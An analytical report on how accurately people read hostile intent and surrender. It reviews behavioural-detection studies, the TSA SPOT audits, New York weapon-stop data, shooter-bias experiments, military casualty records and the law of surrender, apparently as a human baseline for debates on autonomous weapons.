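Many of the studies, including seven of CREST's 11, also set out to compare experts with novices. A finding that experts are no better does not show that nobody can do the task, because both groups could be equally good at it.

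The reviewers are right that the evidence is limited. An army or a police force can't predict how its own people would perform in real encounters from four or eleven small studies, nearly all using video.

### What context adds

Marchment and Gill report that familiarity with an area may improve detection. They think observers need to know what is normal for each location because few signs of hostility are reliable everywhere. For example, a man standing still for ten minutes is unremarkable at a bus stop but odd beside a bank's staff entrance.

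Relationships between people in a scene matter too. Grant and Williams tracked observers' eyes and asked what had made them suspicious. The more accurate observers looked at the faces of people who were alone, but at the bodies of people who were interacting. They also worked out who was with whom. An observer who knows that three men are together and a fourth is not will notice when the fourth comes too close.

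Security staff can sometimes make intent easier to judge by reminding people of security. In research that Marchment and Gill summarize, observers were better at telling innocent people from hostile ones when those people had encountered such reminders during their task. The reminders presumably unsettle people with something to hide more than others. Training may also help, although only one of CREST's 11 studies tested it. *What works in behavioural recognition?*, a systematic review of 55 articles from several disciplines, found mixed results on reading other people's behaviour but concluded that people can learn to do it better.

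This evidence somewhat supports the claim that people rely on context to judge intent. But context helps only people who have it. An operator watching an unfamiliar street through a camera on another continent may lack the context that a guard has after years at the same station.

### How much a movement gives away

A movement can contain a good deal of information about intention that observers cannot use. Cavallo and colleagues had 17 people reach for a bottle, to drink or to pour from it, and recorded their hand movements with motion-capture cameras. A simple statistical classifier using 16 measurements, such as wrist height, identified the intention behind 92.3% of the reaches that were not used to train it.

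New volunteers then watched videos of the reaches, each ending when the fingers touched the bottle. The researchers combined the volunteers' answers and confidence ratings into a score called the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that an observer rates a randomly chosen pouring reach as more pour-like than a randomly chosen drinking reach, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Reaches shown | Observers' score |
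|---|---|
| 100 reaches typical of their intention | AUC 0.608 |
| 256 reaches, typical and untypical | AUC 0.531, not reliably above chance |
| 100 reaches chosen as the easiest to read | 67.7% correct |

To choose the easiest reaches, the researchers used a model of how earlier observers had made their decisions. Those observers had relied on a few features, especially the height of the wrist late in the reach, so reaches that showed these features clearly were easier to judge.

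In lens-model terms, the reaches contained valid cues that people mostly failed to use. That differs from lie detection, where the cues are weak, and it suggests that a machine could beat people at this task by a wide margin. However, the classifier had exact positions from markers on the hand, while the observers had ordinary video, and some of what the markers recorded may not have been visible in the video. The task was also very simple, with one bottle, two possible intentions and nobody trying to hide anything, whereas an attacker has good reason to make his reach look ordinary.

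### The airport programme

The largest attempt to read hostile intent from behaviour took place in American airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began rolling out a programme called SPOT in its 2007 budget year. By 2012 it employed about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme. The officers scanned queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, spending less than 30 seconds on the average passenger. They had learned 94 signs and added up points for the ones they saw. A passenger with enough points got a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation. If the total rose further, or the officers found something like a forged passport, they called the police.

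*Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, concluded that the available evidence did not show that behavioural signs could identify dangerous passengers. At the 49 airports it analyzed, officers picked out about 61,000 passengers over two years. They referred about 8,700 to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of all those picked out. The recorded reasons for arrest included false documents, drugs, undeclared currency and outstanding warrants.

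A low arrest rate doesn't prove that the officers lacked skill. Suppose one passenger in a million is an attacker, and an excellent screener catches 90% of attackers while wrongly stopping only one innocent passenger in a thousand. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people this screener stops will be an attacker. Nobody could tell excellent SPOT screeners from useless ones, because arrests for drugs or unpaid warrants are weak evidence of skill at finding terrorists, and nobody knew how many dangerous passengers the screeners had missed.

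The government had tried to find out by comparing SPOT with random selection. Its 2011 study reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. But the officers knew which passengers they had chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers selected for their behaviour also started the search with points against them, while random passengers started with few or none, and both needed the same total before officers called the police. More of the first group therefore met a police officer, and only the police could make an arrest. Some officers also didn't select at random. At one airport they called out a number that came to mind, such as seven, and took the seventh passenger.

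GAO also found that officers applied the signs inconsistently. Individual officers picked out between 0 and 26 passengers per 160 hours worked, and the airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO tested. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said colleagues could interpret some signs differently. The threshold for picking out a passenger therefore varied between officers and between airports.

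Thresholds may also vary with a passenger's appearance. GAO describes a 2010 study of a similar programme abroad, in which airport security followed up more often on passengers selected for their behaviour than on those selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers selected for their behaviour with others who had similar physical attributes. They concluded that the original difference had more to do with profiling than with behaviour.

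The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, disputed the audit. According to GAO's later updates, Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. TSA cut the list of signs from 94 to 36, then ended the separate programme in its 2017 budget year and moved the officers into ordinary screening.

The evidence for the shorter list was poor too. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked the 178 sources that TSA cited and judged that 175 gave no valid support for the signs. More than three quarters were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Twenty-eight of the 36 signs had no valid supporting evidence. TSA still began training screeners on the shorter list in August 2017, according to the trade publication HSToday.

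### Stops for suspected weapons

Police records offer a test with better ground truth, because an officer who stops someone on suspicion of carrying a weapon soon finds out whether there is one. *Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) analyzed 760,502 such stops in New York between 2008 and 2012. In 2011 and 2012, officers found a weapon in 3% of them. Most of these weapons were knives, and only about one in eight was a gun. Policing researchers call this 3% the "hit rate", but in signal detection terms it is the positive predictive value. The hit rate in signal detection would be the share of armed people whom officers stopped, which can't be calculated because nobody knows how many armed people they failed to stop.

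Goel and colleagues then asked how much better the officers could have done with what they knew before each stop. They fitted a statistical model to the forms officers completed in 2009 and 2010, which record details such as the place, the time and the reasons for suspicion, and used it to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in each of 288,158 later stops. In 43% of these stops, the estimated chance was below 1%. Officers would have recovered half of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops with the highest estimated chances.

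A much simpler rule did nearly as well. An officer would add three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for the sights and sounds of crime, and make the stop if the total reached a level set for the area. This rule would have recovered half the weapons with 8% of the stops. "Furtive movements", a reason officers could tick on the form, added nothing to the prediction. The useful clues mostly concerned objects, which fits the experiments on concealed weapons. However, the data cover only people officers had already decided to stop, so furtive movements might still distinguish those people from everyone else on the street. Officers also filled in the forms after the stop, and some may have ticked whatever justified it.

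After court rulings against the practice and the election of a mayor who opposed it, New York's police cut these stops by 88%, from 33,683 in the last four months of 2012 to 3,985 in the same months of 2013. The share that produced a weapon rose from 3% to 11%, so the number of weapons found fell by only a little over half, from about 1,000 to about 440. If officers had been unable to tell likely carriers from unlikely ones, the share would have stayed at 3%. The rise suggests that they had some ability to do so but had been stopping people on very weak suspicion, although a shift towards places where stops were more likely to find weapons could produce the same pattern. Using the model to choose the same number of stops would have raised the share to 17%.

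Officers also seemed to need less evidence to stop a Black person than a white person. They found weapons on 2.5% of the Black people they stopped, 3.6% of the Hispanic people and 11% of the white people. Much of the gap arose because police made many stops that rarely turned up weapons in mainly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, especially in public housing. But Goel and colleagues estimate that white people stopped in the same circumstances as the Black suspects would have had weapons 3.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the Black suspects.

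Even perfect records of this kind would measure how well people detect weapons, not intent, because most people who carry a knife on a given day don't stab anybody.

### Shoot or don't shoot

Unlike street records, laboratory experiments can separate an officer's sensitivity from their threshold. In Correll, Park and colleagues' *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), participants played a video game in which Black and white men appeared holding either a gun or something harmless. Players had to press "shoot" for armed men and "don't shoot" for unarmed ones. White participants pressed "shoot" faster when an armed man was Black, and "don't shoot" faster when an unarmed man was white. When the researchers shortened the time limit, the bias showed up in mistakes. Players could tell guns from other objects equally well whatever the man's race, but had a lower threshold for shooting Black men.

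In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues gave a version of the game to 124 Denver police officers, 127 Denver residents and 113 officers from 14 states. Players had 850 milliseconds to respond, and the harmless objects were a wallet, a drink can and two mobile phones. In the table, a threshold of zero means players leaned neither way, and a negative threshold means they leaned towards shooting.

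| | d′, Black men | d′, white men | Threshold, Black men | Threshold, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver residents | 3.12 | 3.24 | −0.087 | −0.026 |
| Denver officers | 3.54 | 3.50 | −0.032 | 0.006 |
| Officers from 14 states | 3.42 | 3.43 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

Both groups of officers were better than the residents at telling guns from other objects. This is the clearest advantage for police in any of the experiments described here, and it concerns a skill that they practise. The thresholds c and the sensitivities d′ together determine how often a player shoots an unarmed man:

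z(F) = −c − d′/2

For the residents, this gives a false-alarm rate of about 7.0% for Black men and 5.5% for white men. Roughly half of that gap comes from the threshold and half from the residents' slightly lower sensitivity when the man was Black. For the Denver officers, the rate is about 4% for both Black and white men.

Officers still showed bias. Like the residents, they took about 15 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man than an unarmed white man. Correll and colleagues think that training helps officers override a stereotype without removing it. The evidence that officers' thresholds were less biased than the residents' is only suggestive, because the overall difference between the three groups was not significant.

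The high d′ values, above 3, measure how well players identified an object in plain view. Players didn't have to judge what anyone meant to do with it, because under the rules of the game every armed man was a threat. A real officer may face an armed man who is a plain-clothes colleague or a frightened householder.

The game's scoring helps explain how fear could affect such decisions. A player gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and lost 40 for failing to shoot him. The player gained 5 points for sparing an unarmed man and lost 20 for shooting him. Under this scoring, the best policy is to shoot whenever the chance that the man is armed exceeds one in three. If the penalty for failing to shoot an armed man doubled to 80, that threshold would fall to about 22%. An officer who is afraid of being killed may behave like a player facing the larger penalty, and so would shoot more unarmed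 people even if he saw just as clearly as before.

Such a shift causes far more additional false alarms when the evidence is weak. Suppose an initially unbiased observer lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, whether from fear or because of the other person's race. At a d′ of 3.5, as in the game, false alarms rise from about 4% to 11%. At a d′ of 0.2, which is closer to what people achieve when looking for hidden weapons, they rise from 46% to 66%.

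## How often do soldiers misread hostile intent?

Nobody knows how often soldiers misread hostile intent. Military and UN records show that these mistakes killed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, and they provide a good deal of detail about how this happened. But most of the records cover only incidents in which someone died, so they leave out nearly all the occasions when a soldier judged correctly.

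### What counts as imminent

US troops may fire in self-defence at someone who commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has chosen to protect. It also includes a threat to use force to obstruct the troops' mission. Hostile intent is much harder to judge than a hostile act because the attack hasn't happened yet. Whether force is imminent depends on everything US forces know at the time, and "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". These definitions come from the Standing Rules of Engagement, a partly secret instruction from 2005, and the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) reprints their wording.

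*Tackling Tough Calls* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2016), which draws on about 50 interviews with soldiers, veterans and other experts, criticizes this wording as vague and too broad. The wording specifies what "imminent" need not mean but sets no outer time limit. Earlier US rules were narrower, and so are NATO's. But there is a case for some breadth, because the very narrow view of self-defence typical of European countries can stop soldiers from responding to ambiguous threats (Gaston, 2017).

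A vague definition also makes it hard to say what counts as a mistake. Suppose a man is burying a bomb he means to set off tomorrow. Two observers who agree about his plans might still disagree about whether he is an imminent threat. And because soldiers are judged on what they knew at the time, a soldier who shoots a harmless person may have followed the rule, so an investigation that clears him does not show that he read the person correctly.

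Some killings don't involve a judgment of intent. Once the US government declares an armed group hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for threatening behaviour, unless those members are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. Mistakes in those attacks are errors in identifying people.

The definition doesn't seem to have changed since the Harvard clinic criticized it. In 2016 the clinic reported that the military was revising the rules and had expected to publish new ones in 2014. The 2020 handbook still lists the 2005 version as current. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement*, a response to a speech in which Hegseth attacked "stupid rules of engagement", also lists it as current. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* described the 2005 instruction as the baseline in March 2026. But commanders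 adapt the standing rules for each mission, and much of what they add is secret, so soldiers' instructions may have changed a good deal.

### Five steps at a checkpoint

Soldiers at a checkpoint or in a convoy may have only seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb. US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan learned a procedure for this, known as escalation of force, as a list of "5 Ss":

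1. Shout, signal or sound a horn to get the driver's attention.
2. Shock the driver with a dazzling laser or a spotlight.
3. Show a weapon and the intention to use it.
4. Take a split second to look again and reconsider.
5. Shoot to disable or eliminate the threat.

Sergeant Graham Phillips, an Iraq veteran, described his unit's procedure for approaching cars to the Harvard clinic. The soldiers first pointed their weapons' lasers at the ground in front of a car, then at the windscreen. If the car kept coming, they would fire a warning shot to one side, then shoot the engine block, and finally the windscreen.

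An earlier version of the 5 Ss was a guide to how much force soldiers should use after they had decided that someone was hostile. The later version helps them decide whether someone is hostile. It resembles the better interview methods for detecting lies, because the soldier does something that innocent people and attackers should respond to differently.

Innocent drivers fail to stop for many reasons. Soldiers told the clinic about people rushing a pregnant woman to hospital, a car with faulty brakes, and drivers who were on the phone, had the radio on or weren't wearing their glasses. One officer recalled that when people came too close and the unit started the procedure, nine times out of ten they just weren't paying attention. An Army lawyer explained that if a car keeps speeding after a warning shot, soldiers may assume that the driver saw the shot, knows the rules and is deliberately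 breaking them.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in 1,000 cars that come too close belongs to an attacker, that attackers never stop, and that 2% of innocent drivers miss any given warning. After one warning, one attacker and about 20 innocent drivers are still coming, so a car that hasn't stopped has about a 5% chance of being hostile. If the innocent drivers who missed the first warning were as likely as anyone else to notice a second, that chance would rise to about 71%. But some drivers can't respond to any warning, for example because their brakes have failed. If that is true of half the innocent drivers who missed the first warning, the chance after the second is only about 9%. Repeating a warning is therefore much less informative than it seems, unless the new warning overcomes whatever made the last one fail, as a laser might if a driver's radio drowned out the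 shouting.

When soldiers search a house, their arrival can cause the behaviour that alarms them. In March 2010, troops looking for a Taliban commander in Wardak province called in three languages for everyone to come outside. They found a man still inside a building, thought he showed hostile intent and killed him, but he turned out to be elderly. That month General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force in Afghanistan, warned his troops that they sometimes mistook an Afghan man's instinct to defend his home for an insurgent attack.

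Distance makes intent even harder to judge. An Army lawyer told the clinic that troops on the ground might recognize a man digging at night as a farmer working on an irrigation ditch, while a helicopter crew might immediately think he was planting a bomb. Gaston reports that international forces killed Afghan civilians for tending ditches and crops, for coming too close to convoys and for running away.

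### What the casualty figures count

The UN mission in Afghanistan recorded civilian deaths by type of operation. The Harvard clinic added up the deaths from three types in which troops often have to judge hostile intent.

| Type of operation | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and convoys | 41 | 36 | 45 | 38 | 14 | 31 | 205 |
| Searches and night raids | not counted | 98 | 80 | 63 | 54 | 37 | 332 |
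| Air strikes | 552 | 359 | 171 | 187 | 126 | 118 | 1,513 |
| All civilian deaths caused by pro-government forces | 828 | 596 | 440 | 410 | 316 | 341 | 2,931 |

The three types account for 2,050 deaths, about 70% of the total. "Pro-government forces" covers Afghan troops and all their foreign allies, so the count is not limited to deaths caused by American troops. Insurgents killed more civilians than pro-government forces did.

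The clinic acknowledges that nobody knows how many of the 2,050 people died because a soldier misread their intent. The number could be far lower, because a bomb can hit the right target and also kill the family next door without anyone misreading intent. Air strikes, where this is most likely, caused about three quarters of the deaths. The number could also be higher than 2,050, because soldiers can misread intent in other kinds of ground fighting, and the UN thought it had undercounted deaths in night raids.

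Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the US military, gives a more direct figure in a report for the research organization CNA (2018). He attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, meaning that troops attacked civilians they mistook for the enemy. The Harvard clinic quotes an earlier Pentagon study, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), as calling misidentification the primary cause. Lewis wrote that study too, so it isn't independent confirmation.

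Misidentification also covers more than misread intent. In May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw figures who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day that week, including from a position near there. None of the figures wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four others, aged between 6 and 17, who were cutting grass for their animals with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The soldiers were wrong about the supposed weapon, the people and the activity. Given those mistakes, it was fairly reasonable to infer that the group was preparing to attack.

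Other misidentifications start with bad information. Lewis reports that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 US casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003, or 17%. In one attack, at Nasiriyah, an American A-10 aircraft killed at least ten Marines after its pilot heard that there were no friendly forces north of a bridge. The pilot was wrong about who was there, and a better reading of the Marines' intentions would not have been the obvious remedy. (Another case, in which a Patriot missile battery shot down a Navy jet, began with a computer's misclassification.)

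The 17% is the share of US casualties caused by friendly fire, not an error rate. If enemy fire and other causes had produced twice as many US casualties, it would have been below 10% with no improvement in anyone's judgment. And if the 19 include the Marines at Nasiriyah, that one incident accounts for more than half of them.

### Three and a half hours in Uruzgan

An unusually well-documented US air strike in Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010 shows how a group can misread intent even with plenty of time. A US Special Forces team had landed before dawn with Afghan soldiers and police to search a village. While waiting for daylight, the team received intelligence that insurgents were about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone then spotted two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed they belonged to the enemy.

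The Predator followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours. A pickup truck joined them. They changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and moved away until they were about 12 kilometres from the team.

Three groups of people had different pictures of what was happening:

- **The imagery analysts** watched the Predator's video from another location. Their descriptions were generally less aggressive than the crew's, and they reported the presence of children. They had no direct line to the troops on the ground.
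- **The Predator crew** received the analysts' reports and spoke to the ground team. They often described the scene as more threatening than the analysts had.
- **The ground force**, which had to make the decision, didn't know that the analysts had reported children. It believed that the vehicles were an immediate threat.

Helicopters attacked the vehicles with missiles and then fired rockets at individual people. The pilots stopped when they saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan suggested they were women. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) reports that the attack killed at least 16 civilians and possibly as many as 23.

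Holder studied the transcripts and investigations, concentrating on how the Americans established that a strike would be lawful. They needed to identify weapons and "military aged males" in the vehicles and to interpret the vehicles' movements as hostile. The vehicles were driving away, but the Americans could describe this as "flanking", a manoeuvre to attack from the side. Holder argues that they had already decided on a strike and looked for evidence that would satisfy the rules, without seriously considering that the passengers might not be insurgents. He doesn't accuse them of knowingly attacking civilians.

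The intelligence warning may explain much of this without any preoccupation with legality, since people who expect an attack tend to see one coming. Holder also accepts that one incident can't show how common the pattern is. But both explanations involve the same reasoning error. If driving towards the team is a sign of attack and driving away is a sign of flanking, then the direction of travel is not evidence of intent, and watching it for three hours should not have made anyone more confident.

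The Uruzgan attack also raises the question of whose accuracy to measure. The analysts noticed the children, but the people who decided to attack never heard about them, so a test of how well analysts interpret video would not have detected the failure.

Lewis describes a study in which drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of crewed aircraft, despite their good cameras and precise weapons. He blames the wider process, including a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. The comparison covers only one period of one war and includes all civilian casualties, not just those from misread intent. Still, it suggests that one crew's carelessness does not fully explain Uruzgan.

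### An airliner taken for a fighter

In the best-known case of expectation distorting such a judgment, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its officers knew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield from which the airliner had just taken off. The airliner flew towards the ship and didn't answer repeated radio warnings.

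The ship's computers recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a code associated with F-14s. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, had watched the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat.

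It is not irrational to be influenced by an expectation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an aircraft is hostile after new evidence are

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is harmless. Suppose that an officer wants to be 90% sure before firing, which means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of approaching aircraft are hostile, the officer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891. If intelligence raises that to 20%, a ratio of 36 is enough. An officer who has good reason to expect an attack should therefore need less evidence.

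The Vincennes crew's mistake was worse than this, because their expectation also seems to have changed how they read the evidence. They started with a high estimate of the danger and then misread the altitude and the code in ways that fitted it, so in effect they counted the expectation twice. A lower decision threshold alone would not explain why they thought a climbing aircraft was descending.

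The crew also had a recent example of the opposite mistake. In May 1987 another American ship, the USS Stark, had not fired at an Iraqi aircraft, which hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Any measure of how well naval officers judge approaching aircraft would need to count both kinds of error.

Experiments after the shootdown tested some of these judgments. In a simulation published in 2001, Bruce Perrin and colleagues asked experienced naval officers to assess ambiguous aircraft. Their assessments changed with the order in which they received the same information. This is evidence of inconsistency, since the order should not matter, but the simulation didn't measure how often officers would be wrong at sea.

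### The missing denominator

These records show that a human decision-maker does not guarantee a good judgment, though they don't establish that people are bad at reading hostile intent in general. Lewis recalls that at UN talks in 2017 an observer worried that an autonomous weapon would fail to notice that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. Soldiers in Afghanistan had already made this mistake several times, killing people who seemed to be a threat and learning only afterwards that they were mentally ill or impaired.

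To calculate the false-alarm rate at checkpoints, we would need to know how many harmless people soldiers assessed, including those they let through. Nobody recorded that number, and different guesses at it give very different rates. The UN counted 41 deaths in checkpoint and convoy incidents in 2008. That would be one death for about every 900 harmless vehicles if troops assessed 100 a day, or one for about every 90,000 if they assessed 10,000 a day.

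Lewis's "about half" is compatible with either rate. It compares misidentification with other causes of civilian casualties, so it would stay the same if soldiers made ten times as many correct decisions. It would rise if pilots got better at avoiding collateral damage while soldiers' judgment of intent stayed the same.

A very low false-alarm rate might not mean much either, because most cars slow down when they see a checkpoint, and a soldier needs no insight to let them pass. Including these easy cases would make almost anyone look accurate. The rate for ambiguous cases, such as cars that ignore the first warning, would be useful, but someone would have to decide which cases were ambiguous without knowing how they turned out.

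The hit rate is no easier to calculate. Armies know when a suicide bomber reaches a checkpoint, but they may not know when a soldier's warning persuades one to turn back. They also can't always tell whether a dead man was an attacker. For example, there may be nobody on the ground to check after an air strike, whereas New York police could search the people they stopped.

For these reasons, the casualty records can't show whether soldiers judge hostile intent better or worse than the people in the laboratory experiments, or than a machine. They are much better evidence of how judgments go wrong. Expectation, distance and lost information recur in otherwise dissimilar cases, although investigators may find such causes easier to see once they know that the victims were harmless.

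### Did soldiers get better?

Civilian casualties caused by international forces in Afghanistan fell by 83% between 2008 and 2014, according to a study by the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force there. If better procedures explain the fall, the human baseline can change, and an AI system that outperforms soldiers working under poor procedures might do worse than soldiers working under good ones.

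The 83% figure is a little unreliable. ISAF published the study in May 2014, before most of that year had happened. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis reports that reliable figures for civilian casualties in Afghanistan were available only from 2009, so the comparison starts from a year with poor data. But UN figures also show a 79% fall in deaths from air strikes between 2008 and 2013.

The procedures changed after an American air strike at Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, by US estimates. McChrystal made protecting Afghan civilians a priority, and planners began to consider the risks to civilians before each operation. They placed snipers in key positions beforehand so that troops would have less need for artillery or bombs. Intelligence staff studied the "pattern of life" in an area to learn what was normal there before anyone had to decide what was suspicious.

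But international forces were also withdrawing by the end of the period. They carried out fewer operations and faced fewer attacks that required air support. The UN did not adjust its death counts for the number of troops or operations.

Deaths from air strikes fell by 69% between 2008 and 2010, while the number of US troops in the country roughly tripled, so withdrawal can't explain the drop. New restrictions on air strikes probably explain a good part of it, but they don't necessarily mean that pilots became better at judging intent. A pilot who is wrong about one target in ten will kill half as many civilians by mistake if he attacks half as often.

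Deaths at checkpoints and around convoys stayed at around 40 a year until 2011, then fell to 14 in 2012, when new procedures for these encounters took effect. The UN thought the drop reflected greater efforts to distinguish civilians from real threats. The number rose to 31 in 2013, but Afghan forces, who may not have received the same training, caused most of those deaths. The numbers are small enough that one or two bad incidents could change the pattern, but it is consistent with the procedures having worked.

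Under signal detection theory, if soldiers had simply raised their threshold for shooting, they would have killed fewer civilians but also missed more attackers, and more soldiers should have died. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found no apparent increase in friendly casualties and no apparent harm to the mission. Soldiers could have become better at telling attackers from civilians, perhaps because they had more time and knew more about the area. They could also have raised their threshold, if real attackers were so rare among the doubtful cases that the extra misses didn't show up in the figures. The available data can't settle which explanation is right, but Lewis stresses that the changes reduced the number of decisions soldiers had to make under immediate pressure.

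So new procedures probably explain a substantial part of the fall, though nobody can say how much. The gains came at least as much from changing the conditions in which soldiers judged intent as from improving the soldiers' judgment. Such gains are easy to lose. In Iraq, checkpoint and convoy incidents caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. US forces there changed their methods that year, and the changes were widely seen as successful, but Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that the lessons didn't seem to have reached Afghanistan.

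The United States now appears to be moving away from the safeguards introduced in Afghanistan. In *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Human Rights Watch accuses Hegseth of weakening the military posts and mechanisms meant to ensure compliance with the laws of war. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting of a civilian-protection group it had helped found. If the safeguards are disappearing, soldiers could make more mistakes than they did in 2014, even if they are just as good at reading people.

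## Do people recognise surrender reliably?

Surrender should be easier to recognise than a lie or a planned attack, because someone surrendering wants the enemy to know it. Soldiers probably recognise it well when a man a few metres away drops his weapon and raises his hands. But there seems to be no controlled study of how accurately they do this, and the historical cases can't be used to calculate an error rate. In several of the best-known cases, the attackers saw the signal and something else went wrong.

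### What the law requires

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or "out of the fight". The ICRC considers the rule binding in civil wars as well as wars between states. It protects three groups:

- people in the enemy's power, such as prisoners
- people who clearly express an intention to surrender
- people who are unconscious, or too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves

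They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

The treaty doesn't define a clear expression. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) sets out a three-part test. The person must do something that clearly shows he has stopped fighting. The enemy must reasonably be able to notice this and respond. And the person must submit unconditionally, which includes obeying his captors' reasonable instructions. Laying down weapons and raising both hands is the most widely accepted signal. A soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising his hands, even if he is still carrying a weapon.

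An attack is unlawful if the attacker recognized, or in the circumstances should have recognized, that the person was hors de combat. An attacker who isn't sure must therefore take any feasible steps to check, such as looking through the binoculars or night-vision goggles he is carrying. The treaty requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, but it has no equivalent rule for a person who might be surrendering. As a result, the person surrendering bears much of the burden of avoiding a mistake.

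For example, during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, an insurgent told officers that his group was unarmed. A policeman said that their leader, Tamás Kaszás, had a gun. After a heated argument, Kaszás drew a pistol from his coat, and the officers shot him. He may have been about to fire the pistol or hand it over. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights didn't need to decide which. It was not convinced that he had laid down his arms, because he had hidden the pistol and never clearly signalled surrender.

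### Sparrow's argument, applied to people

The most detailed account of why surrender is hard to recognize concerns machines. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, grants that an autonomous weapon might be able to tell a tank from a lorry, or even pick out enemy soldiers. To recognize surrender it would also have to see what those soldiers are doing, for instance that they have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up. The signals also vary between countries and between kinds of unit, and the two sides may have different ideas of what a signal means. Sparrow concludes that recognizing surrender is fundamentally a matter of recognizing intentions, and he counts three of them:

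1. The person intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control.
2. He intends the enemy to see this.
3. He intends to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable.

The third is needed because surrender is partly performative, like a promise. If the person really means to stop fighting, giving the signal turns him from a lawful target into a protected person.

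*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 defence of autonomous weapons, rejects this kind of argument. It reads the treaty as requiring soldiers to respond to a clear expression of surrender, but not to work out what an enemy secretly intends. That is a fair reading, and it makes the task easier for people as well as machines. But intent still matters, because an observer has to know which gestures count and judge whether a sudden movement afterwards is a hostile act.

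Sparrow thinks people have an enormous advantage in reading intentions, which he attributes to millennia of primate evolution. He also writes that people "often fail to recognize surrender in war, with tragic results". He gives no figures for either claim. Responding to a surrender involves noticing the signal, knowing what it means, judging whether it is sincere, and being able to accept it. We should therefore ask at each step whether the difficulty he describes is specific to machines.

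### Seeing the signal and knowing what it means

People can miss a surrender signal for the same reasons a machine can, such as smoke, darkness or distance. During the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks fitted with plough blades broke through Iraqi defences and filled in the trenches, burying Iraqi soldiers who had tried to surrender. The US Defense Department argued in its report on the war that an attacker may not see a last-minute surrender, may not recognise it in the confusion, or may be unable to halt an assault in time. Only the first two of these failures concern recognition. The department was defending its own troops, and its general explanation doesn't establish what any particular tank crew saw.

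Conventions for signalling surrender differ, so people can misread a signal even when they see it clearly. Many people think a white flag means surrender, and some armies' manuals define it that way. The American and Canadian manuals say it doesn't necessarily mean surrender, and its traditional meaning is a wish to talk. Soldiers on opposing sides may therefore have learned different meanings for the same flag.

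At Goose Green, during the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two of his men went forward to accept what they took for a surrender, and Argentine fire killed them. What happened is still in dispute. According to Jasutis and colleagues, one group of Argentines was apparently trying to surrender while another was not. If the men who raised the flag also fired, they committed a serious breach of the laws of war. If the shots came from others who didn't know about the flag, there was no attempt to deceive. In that case, the lieutenant may have read the men with the flag correctly but wrongly assumed that they spoke for everyone nearby.

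The conventions are even less certain for people in vehicles. A tank crew can turn the main gun away and climb out, but a pilot can't lay down the aircraft's weapons as visibly, and there is no universally accepted way for an aircrew to surrender in flight. Jasutis and colleagues suggest that aircrew do everything possible to communicate their surrender, including announcing it by radio, jettisoning weapons and lowering the landing gear.

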